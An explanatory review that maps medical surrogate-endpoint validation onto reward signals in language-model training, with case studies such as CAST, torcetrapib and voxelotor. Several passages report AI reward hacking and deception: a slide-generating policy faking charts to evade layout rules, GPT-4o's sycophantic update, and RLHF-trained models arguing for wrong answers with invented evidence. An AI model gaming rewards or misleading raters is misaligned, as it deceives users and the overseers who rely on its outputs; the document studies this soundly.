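# Validating combined reward signals as surrogates for human judgment

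## Surrogates in medicine and reward signals in AI training

A surrogate is a cheap or early measure that stands in for an outcome people care about. Clinical trials have long used surrogates such as blood pressure, because strokes and deaths take years to accumulate. AI developers similarly train language models to score well on an automatic reward signal, because having people carefully judge every response would cost too much. In both fields, the surrogate can improve while the real outcome stays the same or gets worse. Biostatisticians have worked on how to test for this since the 1980s, and in the last two years a few researchers have begun to apply their methods to language models.

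### Surrogate endpoints

In a clinical trial, a surrogate endpoint stands in for the target outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for directly measuring how a patient feels, functions or survives. Under this definition, trialists must also have grounds to expect that the surrogate predicts the treatment's effect on that outcome.

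Blood pressure is a familiar surrogate. One trial that Manyara and colleagues use as an example measured the change in daytime systolic pressure two months after patients entered, as a surrogate for stroke, coronary heart disease, heart failure and death from any cause. A trial of 1,000 people might see ten strokes in a year, too few to tell a good drug from a useless one, but it yields 1,000 blood pressure readings in two months. Using the surrogate can therefore make the trial shorter, smaller and cheaper. Sometimes the target outcome is also unpleasant or hard to measure. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) cites an example from 1989, in which the peak level of a cardiac enzyme in the blood was a surrogate for the damage that a heart attack does to the heart muscle.

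Manyara and colleagues report that between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their primary outcome, depending on the disease and on how strictly one defines the term. Using a surrogate leaves uncertainty about what the treatment does for patients. It also yields less evidence about harms, since a small, short trial is less likely to detect side effects.

The condition about treatment effects matters because a treatment can improve a surrogate without improving the outcome. People with high blood pressure have more strokes, but this doesn't show that lowering blood pressure with a particular drug prevents strokes, because the drug may have other effects on the body. A drug can even improve the surrogate and kill patients, as antiarrhythmic drugs did in the CAST trial.

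### Training a language model on reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of training a chatbot on people's preferences. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a raw language model on example conversations, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. Then they show human raters different responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey for statisticians also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that comparing responses is much easier than writing an ideal one.

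From these choices the developers train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced, so that it produces one number per response instead of text. Under the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two scores matters:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If response A scores one point higher than response B, raters should prefer A about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88% of the time. These percentages depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score wouldn't change them. A developer therefore can't tell from a score of 7 alone whether a response is good.

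In the training loop that follows, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores each one. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Scores count as high or low relative to those of the policy's other responses. In one simple variant, the algorithm subtracts the average score of the other responses from each response's score. If four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the best gets +1.33, the worst gets −1.33, and the two in the middle get 0 and have no influence. InstructGPT's training loop used about 31,000 prompts.

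Without a brake, the loop can carry the policy far from where it started, into responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise becomes:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when both models give every response the same probability, and it grows quickly when the policy favours responses that the starting model would hardly ever write. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty, which is the same for a useful change as for a harmful one of equal size. Lambert notes that many teams training models to reason through mathematics and code have switched the penalty off.

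### Where reward signals come from

Developers train on surrogates because human judgment is expensive. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician's review of a drafted clinical note, which no developer could afford for every response in a training run. A cheaper signal, such as a reward model, has to score the responses instead.

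An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt to grade responses, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the price of one from an AI model at less than a cent. By Lambert's rule of thumb, human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI-generated data have low noise and high bias. The bias is a problem for a surrogate because collecting more labels averages out noise but does not remove bias.

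Rule checks need no judge. A program compares the final answer with the known solution, runs the code, or tests whether the response has the required format. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the scores from such checks as deterministic and reproducible. However, the checks work only where a criterion is explicit and a machine can verify it, and they are only as good as the rule's coverage. For example, running tests on code does not show whether a beginner would understand the accompanying explanation.

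User feedback is another signal, and it includes what people do as well as what they say. Lambert lists asking for another answer, closing the tab and writing an angry message. These signals come from real users, whereas a reward model learns from paid raters in a controlled setting. They are also hard to interpret, since someone who closes the tab may be annoyed or may have found what they wanted.

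Since each signal misses something, developers merge several into a combined reward. The last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combined rule-based checks on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared several mixtures. Training was more effective and steadier with a reward that combined rubric scores, an overall score and code-based checks than with one that had fewer parts. However, the comparison used a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, so it is not very surprising that adding program checks helped. The result also doesn't show what human readers would have thought of the responses.

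*CogEvol* (2026), on a system that generates teaching material, gives a concrete formula for slides:

reward = 0.6 × grade from a vision-language model + 0.4 × grade from layout rules

Both grades run from 0 to 5. With these weights, a slide with grades of 4.5 and 2 scores 3.5, and so does a slide with grades of 3 and 4.25, even if a teacher would prefer one of them. The developers also went through five versions of the layout rules because the policy kept finding ways around them. At one point it began making fake charts out of styled text, which the rules for charts didn't cover.

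### How the two fields correspond

Most of the parts line up:

| Clinical trials | Training on reward |
|---|---|
| Patient | Single response to a prompt |
| Treatment | Training change, such as a new reward model or new weights in a combined reward |
| Trial, with a treated group and a control group | One training run, whose policy human raters compare with a baseline |
| Surrogate, such as blood pressure | Reward signal or combined reward |
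| Clinical outcome, such as stroke or death | Considered human judgment |

Comparing treatments is in one respect easier for an AI developer than for a medical researcher. A patient in an ordinary trial gets either the drug or the placebo, but a developer can give the same prompt to both the new policy and the baseline and have a rater read the two answers side by side.

The row about trials matters most, because medicine distinguishes two kinds of evidence for a surrogate, and they answer different questions.

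Individual-level surrogacy is how well the surrogate predicts the target outcome for individual patients or responses. A reward model has it to the extent that the responses it scores highly are the ones careful raters judge to be good.

Trial-level surrogacy is how well an intervention's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the target outcome, across many interventions. A reward model has trial-level surrogacy to the extent that the training changes that raise its scores most also raise human ratings most.

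A surrogate can meet the individual-level condition without meeting the trial-level one, and the reverse is also possible. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) proves this by constructing a case of each. In the first, a treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, which is a strict form of the individual-level condition. This holds perfectly within every intervention, yet effects on the surrogate do not predict effects on the outcome. The reverse is perhaps easier to picture. A signal may be so noisy that it is nearly useless on any one response, while its average over 10,000 responses tracks quality closely from one policy to the next. A developer who wants to know whether a higher score after training means a better model needs trial-level evidence, but the usual check, whether a judge agrees with human labels on individual responses, provides individual-level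 evidence.

This explicit use of surrogate theory for evaluating language models is recent. People in the field also use "surrogate" more loosely, to mean a stand-in with no procedure for deciding whether it is a good one. Liu and colleagues, for example, call the learned reward a "surrogate objective" for training. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, treated an LLM judge's score as a surrogate in the medical sense. In October 2026, Schultzberg introduced trial-level surrogacy, treating each change to an AI product as a trial. Schultzberg's outcome is what users go on to do, such as whether a support request stays resolved, and the real data in the paper come from 183 tests of headlines on the website Upworthy. The table extends this scheme by analogy to training runs and human judgment.

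### Where the correspondence is strained

Death is about as firm an outcome as science has, but human judgment of a response is itself a measurement. Liu and colleagues describe the feedback behind reward models as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next. A larger panel helps with disagreement, but raters can also err in the same direction, which is a more serious problem. Lambert recounts how an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". Preference data can reinforce such behaviour when raters give too much weight to a supportive tone. A reward signal that predicted those raters perfectly would reproduce their mistake and still pass a validation study that used the same raters.

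Data are also scarce at the level that matters most, the training run. Each run yields one pair of numbers, the gain on the signal and the gain in human ratings, and one pair isn't enough to tell whether the two move together. Medicine can pool trials that many groups have run over decades, but a developer needs a training run and a new round of human ratings for every point. Schultzberg's running example assumes a log of 200 past changes, while Lambert puts individual experimental runs in research on large-scale reinforcement learning at 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. A team could collect points faster from changes that need less compute, such as edits to a prompt. But the method requires the past changes and the new one to come from the same class, and there is no particular reason to think that prompt edits and training runs do.

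The most important difference is that every training update moves the policy toward behavior that scored well, while a blood pressure pill's composition stays fixed during a trial. Drug companies do choose compounds partly by their effect on surrogates, but they choose from a limited number of candidates, while a training run can make thousands of updates.

In a stylised model from Dandapanthula and colleagues, a good response has a true value of 0 and a bad one −1. The LLM judge scores good responses at 0 but gives bad ones a positive score. Suppose that score is +1, and that the starting model writes a bad response 1% of the time. The judge looks excellent on the starting model's output, because it scores about 99 responses in 100 correctly and its average error is 0.02 points.

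Suppose the starting model is now trained against this judge. If training reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, it multiplies the probability of each response by e^(score/β) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β at 0.2, the factor for a bad response is e^5, or about 148, and bad responses go from 1% of the output to 60%. The judge's average score rises from 0.01 to 0.60, while the true average falls from −0.01 to −0.60. With β at 0.1, more than 99% of the output is bad. A developer who had checked the judge beforehand on 100 responses from the starting model would have had a 37% chance of seeing no bad ones.

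## Drugs that improved a surrogate and did not help patients

The judge in that example is invented, but medicine has real cases of the same kind. Several drugs have improved a trusted surrogate while patients did no better or died sooner. The six drugs in the main cases below acted on heartbeats, cholesterol, tumour growth and haemoglobin, and they didn't all fail for the same reason.

### How a surrogate can fail

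Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996), used arrows to show the possible causal links between a disease, a treatment, a surrogate and the patient's outcome. In the most favourable diagram, the disease and the treatment both affect the outcome only through the surrogate, so measuring the surrogate is enough to judge the treatment. The other diagrams show four ways this can fail.

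A surrogate may fail because it isn't on the causal path to the outcome. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, give the example of pregnant women with HIV. Women with low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to pass the infection to their babies. But the amount of virus in the mother's blood drives both the cell count and the transmission. A treatment that raised the cell count late in pregnancy without reducing the amount of virus would not protect the baby. Length could play the same part in a reward signal. If careful answers tend to be long, a signal that favours length will look accurate until a policy learns to pad its answers.

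A disease can also harm patients through several pathways, while the drug acts only on the one that involves the surrogate. In a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines, the one that produced stronger antibody responses to two components of the bacterium prevented 58% of cases, while the other prevented 85%. Fleming and Powers think the second vaccine most likely did better because it also raised immunity to components that the two antibody measurements didn't cover.

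Relying on a surrogate can also lead to the opposite error, missing a benefit because the drug works in a way that doesn't affect the surrogate. Interferon cut serious infections by 70% in chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder, but had no detectable effect on how well patients' cells killed bacteria. The investigators had seriously considered using bacterial killing as the main endpoint, which might have led them to reject an effective drug.

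Finally, the drug can cause harm that the surrogate doesn't measure, which Fleming and Powers call an off-target effect. This is the most dangerous of the four because it can make a treatment worse than no treatment.

Even when a surrogate is on the causal path to the outcome, researchers still need to know how large an effect on it must be, and when it must occur, to help patients. Fleming and Powers describe two drugs that dissolve clots after a heart attack. Ninety minutes after treatment, reteplase had restored full blood flow in 60% of patients and alteplase in 45%. But in a later trial of 15,000 patients, slightly more people died within 30 days on reteplase (7.43% against 7.22%). Researchers then returned to the earlier data and found that at 30 minutes, reteplase had restored full flow in 27% of patients and alteplase in 39%.

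### Antiarrhythmic drugs in CAST

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them would save lives.

The investigators recruited people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour, with few or no symptoms. They first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those in whom a drug suppressed the beats, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone who entered the comparison. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).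 Arrhythmias, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

*Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already approved both drugs for life-threatening arrhythmias, and for milder ones that caused symptoms if the doctor judged the benefit worth the risk. The approval did not cover the symptom-free patients in CAST. Doctors prescribed the drugs to such patients anyway, although no trial had shown that this helped them live longer. Manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs when the CAST results came out.

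Fleming and Powers attribute the deaths to off-target effects, and this seems right. If the extra beats had been only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have been useless, but it wouldn't have more than doubled the death rate. Antiarrhythmic drugs can cause dangerous arrhythmias, though the investigators never established how these two drugs caused the deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the finding from heart attack survivors to people with different heart conditions.

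When a developer keeps only the training runs that raise the reward, it is much like randomising only the patients who responded to a drug. This selection guarantees that the surrogate improves, but it gives no information about what else the training changed.

### Torcetrapib in ILLUMINATE

Torcetrapib seemed even more promising because it improved two surrogates at once. It raises HDL cholesterol, which is higher in people with less heart disease, and lowers LDL cholesterol, which is higher in people with more heart disease. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports on the ILLUMINATE trial, in which 15,067 participants took atorvastatin, a standard statin, either with torcetrapib or alone.

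After patients had taken torcetrapib for a year, their HDL had risen by 72% and their LDL had fallen by 25%. Yet their rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher than on the statin alone, and their death rate was 58% higher (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%). The absolute differences were small. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports 1.2 percentage points for cardiovascular events and 0.4 for deaths, over a median of 550 days. The manufacturer halted development in December 2006, when the trial stopped, and no regulator had approved the drug.

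The case for torcetrapib had relied on experience with statins, which lower LDL and also prevent heart attacks. Fleming and Powers object that a surrogate may work for one class of drugs but fail for another with different side effects, and torcetrapib acts by a different mechanism from statins.

The cause of the harm is still disputed. Fleming and Powers suggest an off-target rise in blood pressure, and systolic pressure rose by 5.4 mm Hg. But according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), patients with larger rises in blood pressure had lower mortality than those with smaller rises. Barter and colleagues found more deaths among patients with larger falls in potassium or larger rises in bicarbonate. This would fit a hormonal side effect, since the hormone aldosterone also rose, but they did this analysis only after seeing the results.

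Off-target harm also does not easily explain why better cholesterol brought no visible benefit. *High-Density Lipoprotein* points out that the harm would have had to cancel all of the expected benefit and cause the extra deaths as well. Dalcetrapib, a related drug that didn't raise blood pressure, provides better evidence. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, a 2024 meta-analysis, reports that dalcetrapib raised HDL by 40% with no significant effect on cardiovascular events. Torcetrapib therefore probably failed in two ways. HDL may not be on the causal path to cardiovascular events, and the drug did some separate damage.

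In the ILLUMINATE trial, two surrogates improved together, but more patients died with the drug than without it. A team with a combined reward could be similarly misled when two of its signals rise together. Relying on evidence from statins, a different class of drug, was also like judging a training run by evidence from prompt edits.

### Bevacizumab and venetoclax

Cancer trials often use progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. A drug can lengthen this time without lengthening overall survival. One reason, according to *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms* (Simon, Al-Sawaf and colleagues, 2024), is that patients whose cancer returns go on to other treatments, which have become more numerous and more effective.

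Bevacizumab (Avastin) slows the growth of blood vessels that feed tumours. In February 2008 the FDA approved it for metastatic breast cancer, alongside the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel. This was an accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease to be sold based on a surrogate while the company runs further trials. The evidence came from one trial, E2100, in which bevacizumab lengthened progression-free survival by 5.5 months, according to The ASCO Post's *FDA Announces Bevacizumab Decision*.

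Two further trials, AVADO and RIBBON1, combined bevacizumab with other chemotherapy. FDA's *BLA 125085 Avastin (bevacizumab) Withdraw Memo* concludes that they failed to confirm the size of the original benefit. The manufacturer, Genentech, disputed this and requested a hearing, where the agency's advisers voted 6–0 for withdrawal. The FDA revoked the approval in November 2011. The commissioner found that the drug did not extend patients' lives and exposed them to harmful side effects (California Healthline, *FDA Withdraws Approval of Avastin for Breast Cancer*). However, bevacizumab was still approved for metastatic breast cancer in more than 80 countries (The Hospitalist, 2011).

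Bevacizumab best fits the diagram in which the drug acts on only one of several paths. Slowing a tumour for a few months may not change when the patient dies if the cancer then spreads by other means. But part of the failure was in measuring the surrogate, because new trials did not reproduce the 5.5-month gain. A developer who trains ten policies and reports the one with the largest gain in reward should also expect that gain to shrink somewhat when retested, since the top policy was probably lucky. The gain is worth measuring again on fresh prompts before asking what it means for users.

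Venetoclax produced a larger gain on the same surrogate, and a worse early result. In the BELLINI trial, 291 people whose multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, had returned or resisted treatment received two standard drugs plus either venetoclax or a placebo. FDA (2019) lists what happened by November 2018:

| | Venetoclax | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Median progression-free survival | 22.4 months | 11.5 months |
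| Patients whose cancer responded | 82% | 68% |
| No detectable residual disease | 13.4% | 1.0% |
| Deaths | 41 of 194 (21.1%) | 11 of 97 (11.3%) |

In a myeloma trial, every measure of the cancer favoured venetoclax, but the death rate was about twice as high among patients who took it. The FDA halted enrolment in March 2019. It had approved the drug for other diseases but not for myeloma.

The gap in deaths narrowed later. *Venetoclax or placebo in combination with bortezomib and dexamethasone* (Kumar, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) reports the final results after a median follow-up of almost four years. The death rate was then 19% higher on venetoclax, with a confidence interval from 20% lower to 77% higher, so the trial doesn't establish that the drug shortens life overall. Venetoclax doubled progression-free survival but brought no detectable gain in overall survival. Kumar and colleagues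 advise against using it in the general population of such patients.

Much of the early harm came from infections, an off-target effect. Infection rates were similar, at 80% on venetoclax and 77% on placebo, but eight patients on venetoclax died of infections and none on placebo did. Progression-free survival counts deaths, but relapses are much more common and dominate the result. Other composite endpoints have the same problem, and an average reward has a similar one. If a new policy gives slightly better answers to most prompts and a dangerous answer to one in a thousand, the average will probably go up. Someone has to look for the dangerous answers separately and record how bad they are.

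Myeloma specialists still accept surrogates despite BELLINI. Simon and colleagues note that in April 2024 the FDA's cancer advisers voted unanimously to accept residual disease as grounds for accelerated approval in myeloma. Venetoclax did best on this measure, by 13.4% to 1.0%. One contrary trial can't refute a relation that holds across many trials, but a company relying on that relation would still have to count deaths.

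### Voxelotor and haemoglobin

In sickle cell disease, abnormal haemoglobin makes red blood cells stiff and sticky. These cells break down early, causing anaemia, and block blood vessels, causing attacks of severe pain. Voxelotor, sold as Oxbryta, raises haemoglobin. In the HOPE trial, 51% of patients on the higher dose gained more than one gram of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood, against 7% on placebo. The FDA gave the drug accelerated approval in 2019 on this evidence, although the trial showed no difference in pain attacks.

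EMA, the European Union's medicines agency, describes a later trial in patients at higher risk of stroke, in which eight children on voxelotor and two on placebo died. In another later trial, on leg ulcers, one patient on voxelotor and none on placebo died in the first 12 weeks, and eight more patients died in the next 12 weeks, when everyone was taking the drug. Patients on voxelotor also had more pain attacks. AABB's *Pfizer Withdraws SCD Drug Due to Safety Concerns* (2024) reports that Pfizer withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2024. In October 2025, EMA recommended keeping the drug's European authorisation suspended.

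The numbers are small. If voxelotor had no effect on deaths and the two groups were of equal size, ten deaths would still split 8–2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time. EMA also notes that patients in two registries at first appeared to have more pain attacks on the drug, but that the final analysis didn't confirm this. The case against voxelotor is that the trials' results were in the same direction, and that no benefit beyond its effect on haemoglobin had been shown to offset the risk.

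This case is hard to assign to a route. Anaemia is only one of the ways the disease does harm, so raising haemoglobin could easily have left the pain attacks unchanged. Extra deaths would also require some off-target harm, and EMA found no clear explanation for them. A reward signal could similarly measure a real defect, such as bad formatting, that isn't the one that hurts users most.

Fleming and Powers describe an older trial in which 1,233 patients with end-stage kidney disease received either a standard or a high dose of epoetin, which stimulates the production of red cells. The surrogate was haematocrit, the percentage of the blood's volume that red cells take up. Across the two groups, patients with a haematocrit ten points higher had about a 30% lower risk of death. Yet the high dose, which raised haematocrit, increased the rate of death or heart attack by 30%, an example of the surrogate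 paradox.

The same pattern could occur in training. Human raters might prefer the higher-scoring responses within both the baseline's outputs and the new policy's. The new policy could also score higher on average and still produce worse responses overall. Only a direct comparison of the two policies would reveal this, just as only the comparison of doses revealed the harm from epoetin.

### Surrogates that have worked

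Surrogates can still be useful, and blood pressure probably has the strongest record. Fleming and Powers describe an analysis that an FDA committee considered in 2005, based on trials with about 500,000 patients. It plotted each trial as one point, with the drug's effect on systolic pressure against its effect on cardiovascular events. Larger reductions in pressure went with larger reductions in events. The analysts checked several classes of drugs separately, in case one class had side effects that another lacked, a check that torcetrapib's supporters didn't have.

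Effects on blood pressure predicted effects on stroke very well, on heart attacks and deaths less well, and on heart failure poorly.

HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, is another successful surrogate. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* lists it among the surrogates that American and European regulators have accepted when licensing drugs, where it stands in for progression to AIDS. It has an advantage over the CD4 count because the virus causes the disease. But in 2012 Fleming and Powers rated large and lasting reductions in viral load as only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, and only in some treatment settings. They put blood pressure in the higher category of validated surrogates.

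A surrogate that has been validated only against another surrogate may not predict the outcome that matters. Simon and colleagues report an analysis of 13 trials in follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing blood cancer, that examined the share of patients still in complete remission after 30 months. A treatment's effect on this share accounted for 88% of the variation in its effect on progression-free survival. But progression-free survival is itself a surrogate. In a separate analysis of 22 follicular lymphoma trials, effects on it accounted for only 15% of the variation in effects on overall survival. Developers can make the same mistake by testing a cheap judge against a more expensive one and never testing the expensive one against human judgment.

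### Early access and the record of accelerated approval

The best argument for surrogates in serious disease is that patients also die while waiting for better evidence. Simon and colleagues estimate that a trial in slow-growing lymphomas would need ten years or more of follow-up to measure survival. If the drug works, everyone who went without it in the meantime missed its benefit. A long remission with tolerable side effects may also be worth having, even if the patient lives no longer.

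The FDA set up its accelerated approval programme in 1992 to deal with this. A company can bring a drug to market on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit, but it must then run confirmatory trials, and the agency can withdraw the drug if they fail. Surrogates are also widely used outside this programme. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* reports that 49% of the main trials behind new FDA-approved uses between 2002 and 2012 used a surrogate as their primary endpoint.

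Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (*JAMA*, 2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs, granted from 2013 to 2017, for more than five years each. The FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, 10 (22%) had been withdrawn, and 7 (15%) were unresolved. Conversion does not require evidence that patients live longer or better, because the FDA may accept a surrogate in the confirmatory trial too. Confirmatory trials had shown improved survival or quality of life for only 20 of the 46 (43%). The count covers only cancer drugs, so it is weak evidence about drugs like voxelotor.

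The programme gave patients at least 20 useful treatments years early, which can be read as a success. But Fleming and Powers point to a problem that this count leaves out. When a drug's benefit is known only through a surrogate, nobody can properly weigh a new side effect against it. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, received accelerated approval because it reduced relapses in short trials. Doctors later found that it could cause an often fatal brain infection. They had to decide whether the risk was acceptable without knowing whether the drug delayed permanent disability.

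Correcting a mistake is also slow. Bevacizumab kept its breast cancer approval for almost four years, and voxelotor stayed on the market for almost five. The FDA tends to confirm or withdraw an approval sooner when the confirmatory trial is already under way at the time of approval. Similarly, an AI developer could start collecting careful human judgments before releasing a model trained on a surrogate. If the developer replaces its models every few months, a study that starts after release may not finish until the model is no longer in use.

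## Choosing the human judgment to validate against

Before testing a reward signal, a developer has to decide which human judgment it should predict. This could be a user's choice between two answers after a minute of reading, a specialist's verdict after an hour of checking reference books, or a report two weeks later on whether the advice worked. A signal can predict one of these well and another badly, so this choice partly determines which signals will pass.

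### Votes, expert review and delayed outcomes

Quick preference votes, which developers use to train reward models, are the cheapest human data, but Lambert puts even a small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. The votes are also noisy. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites 73% agreement between raters on general instructions, where coin flips would give 50%. A vote also records only which response is better, so the preferred response may still be wrong.

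People's ratings are also affected by things unrelated to the response. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six models to work with, and told some of them that it was a stronger or weaker model than it was. Before using it, people who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those who expected a weaker one. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still there. Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their impressions changed, but the quality of the finished work did not. These were impressions of a whole model, so the effect on single votes may be smaller, but raters still shouldn't know which of two policies is the new one.

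Expert review gives qualified people the time and tools to catch errors that a quick reader misses, but it costs much more. One study of programming answers paid students up to $9 for a ten-minute judgment. At that rate, three judgments on each of 1,000 responses would cost up to $27,000, and physicians would charge more. Experts may also value different things from ordinary users. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that an LLM judge's agreement with people varies with the raters' expertise, so a signal that agrees with crowd workers may not agree with specialists.

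Delayed outcomes come closest to what users want from advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice. The researchers asked about this two weeks later, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. Following the advice did not improve people's well-being, so a developer who had counted it as success would have been misled.

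The main drawbacks of a delayed outcome are the wait and the loss of participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and only 439 (37%) answered again about a year later. Those who drop out may differ from those who stay, and researchers can only partly correct for this. Most of what happens to someone in a year also has nothing to do with a chatbot, so a study needs many participants to detect a difference between two policies.

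### When approval is itself a surrogate

People can approve of a response that does them no good. According to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people felt better right after talking to an AI that sought a relationship with them than after talking to one that avoided it. Over a month this advantage shrank, and their psychosocial health did not improve. The 1,604 participants in the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and trusted the model more, even as their prosocial intentions fell.

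If approval is a surrogate, training on it could raise approval without improving the answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

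The models were trained on rewards meant to imitate human approval. For the questions, the reward came from a model trained either on people's judgments of similar arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. For the programs, it came from a check on the two easiest tests. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per question and ten per program.

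| Setting | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that raters approved | Judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. In the first, raters ended up doing worse than chance. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read but passed the few tests that raters wrote.

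This result is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They think these may explain much of the result. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, but the 2024 study is now weak evidence that standard training makes models mislead people. Its finding that raters approved 30% to 47% of the starting models' wrong outputs depends much less on the disputed training. It suggests that three or ten minutes weren't enough for raters to judge outputs reliably, even before any model had been optimised against their judgments.

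*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence. The researchers trained two shopping assistants on feedback from simulated customers. One learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given once the customer had found out whether the product met their needs. 200 real people then each shopped for invented products with one of the assistants. Right after the conversation, they rated the two assistants almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether the product had the feature they needed, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the item, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

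A validation study that used only the immediate ratings would have missed this difference. The researchers collected the later rating without waiting a year by telling people how their purchase had turned out. A developer who knows the consequence of an answer can easily get some of the benefit of a delayed outcome by showing that consequence to raters. For most conversations, though, nobody knows the consequence when the rating is due.

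### Items with more than one reasonable rating

Careful raters may disagree because a question has more than one reasonable answer, which is called rating indeterminacy. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can distort the validation of a judge when the rating form makes people choose a single option.

Suppose 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic. Thirty think it is, 30 think it isn't, and 40 think either answer is reasonable. If those 40 all pick "not toxic" when forced to choose, the comment is officially labeled "not toxic" by 70 votes to 30. If the raters could have ticked every answer they found reasonable, "toxic" and "not toxic" would each have received 70 ticks.

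Suppose a developer tests two LLM judges on this comment. The first detects nothing toxic. The second identifies both readings but answers "toxic" when it has to choose. The first matches the label and the second is marked wrong, although 70 of the 100 raters would have accepted "toxic" as an answer. Over many items, this kind of test favours judges that happen to choose between plausible answers the way the raters do.

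Collecting more forced votes doesn't help, because a 70–30 split looks the same whether the 70 people firmly believed the comment was harmless or found both answers reasonable and had to pick one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot show which answers raters find reasonable, even if raters never make mistakes, unless the form has an option for every case, such as "maybe".

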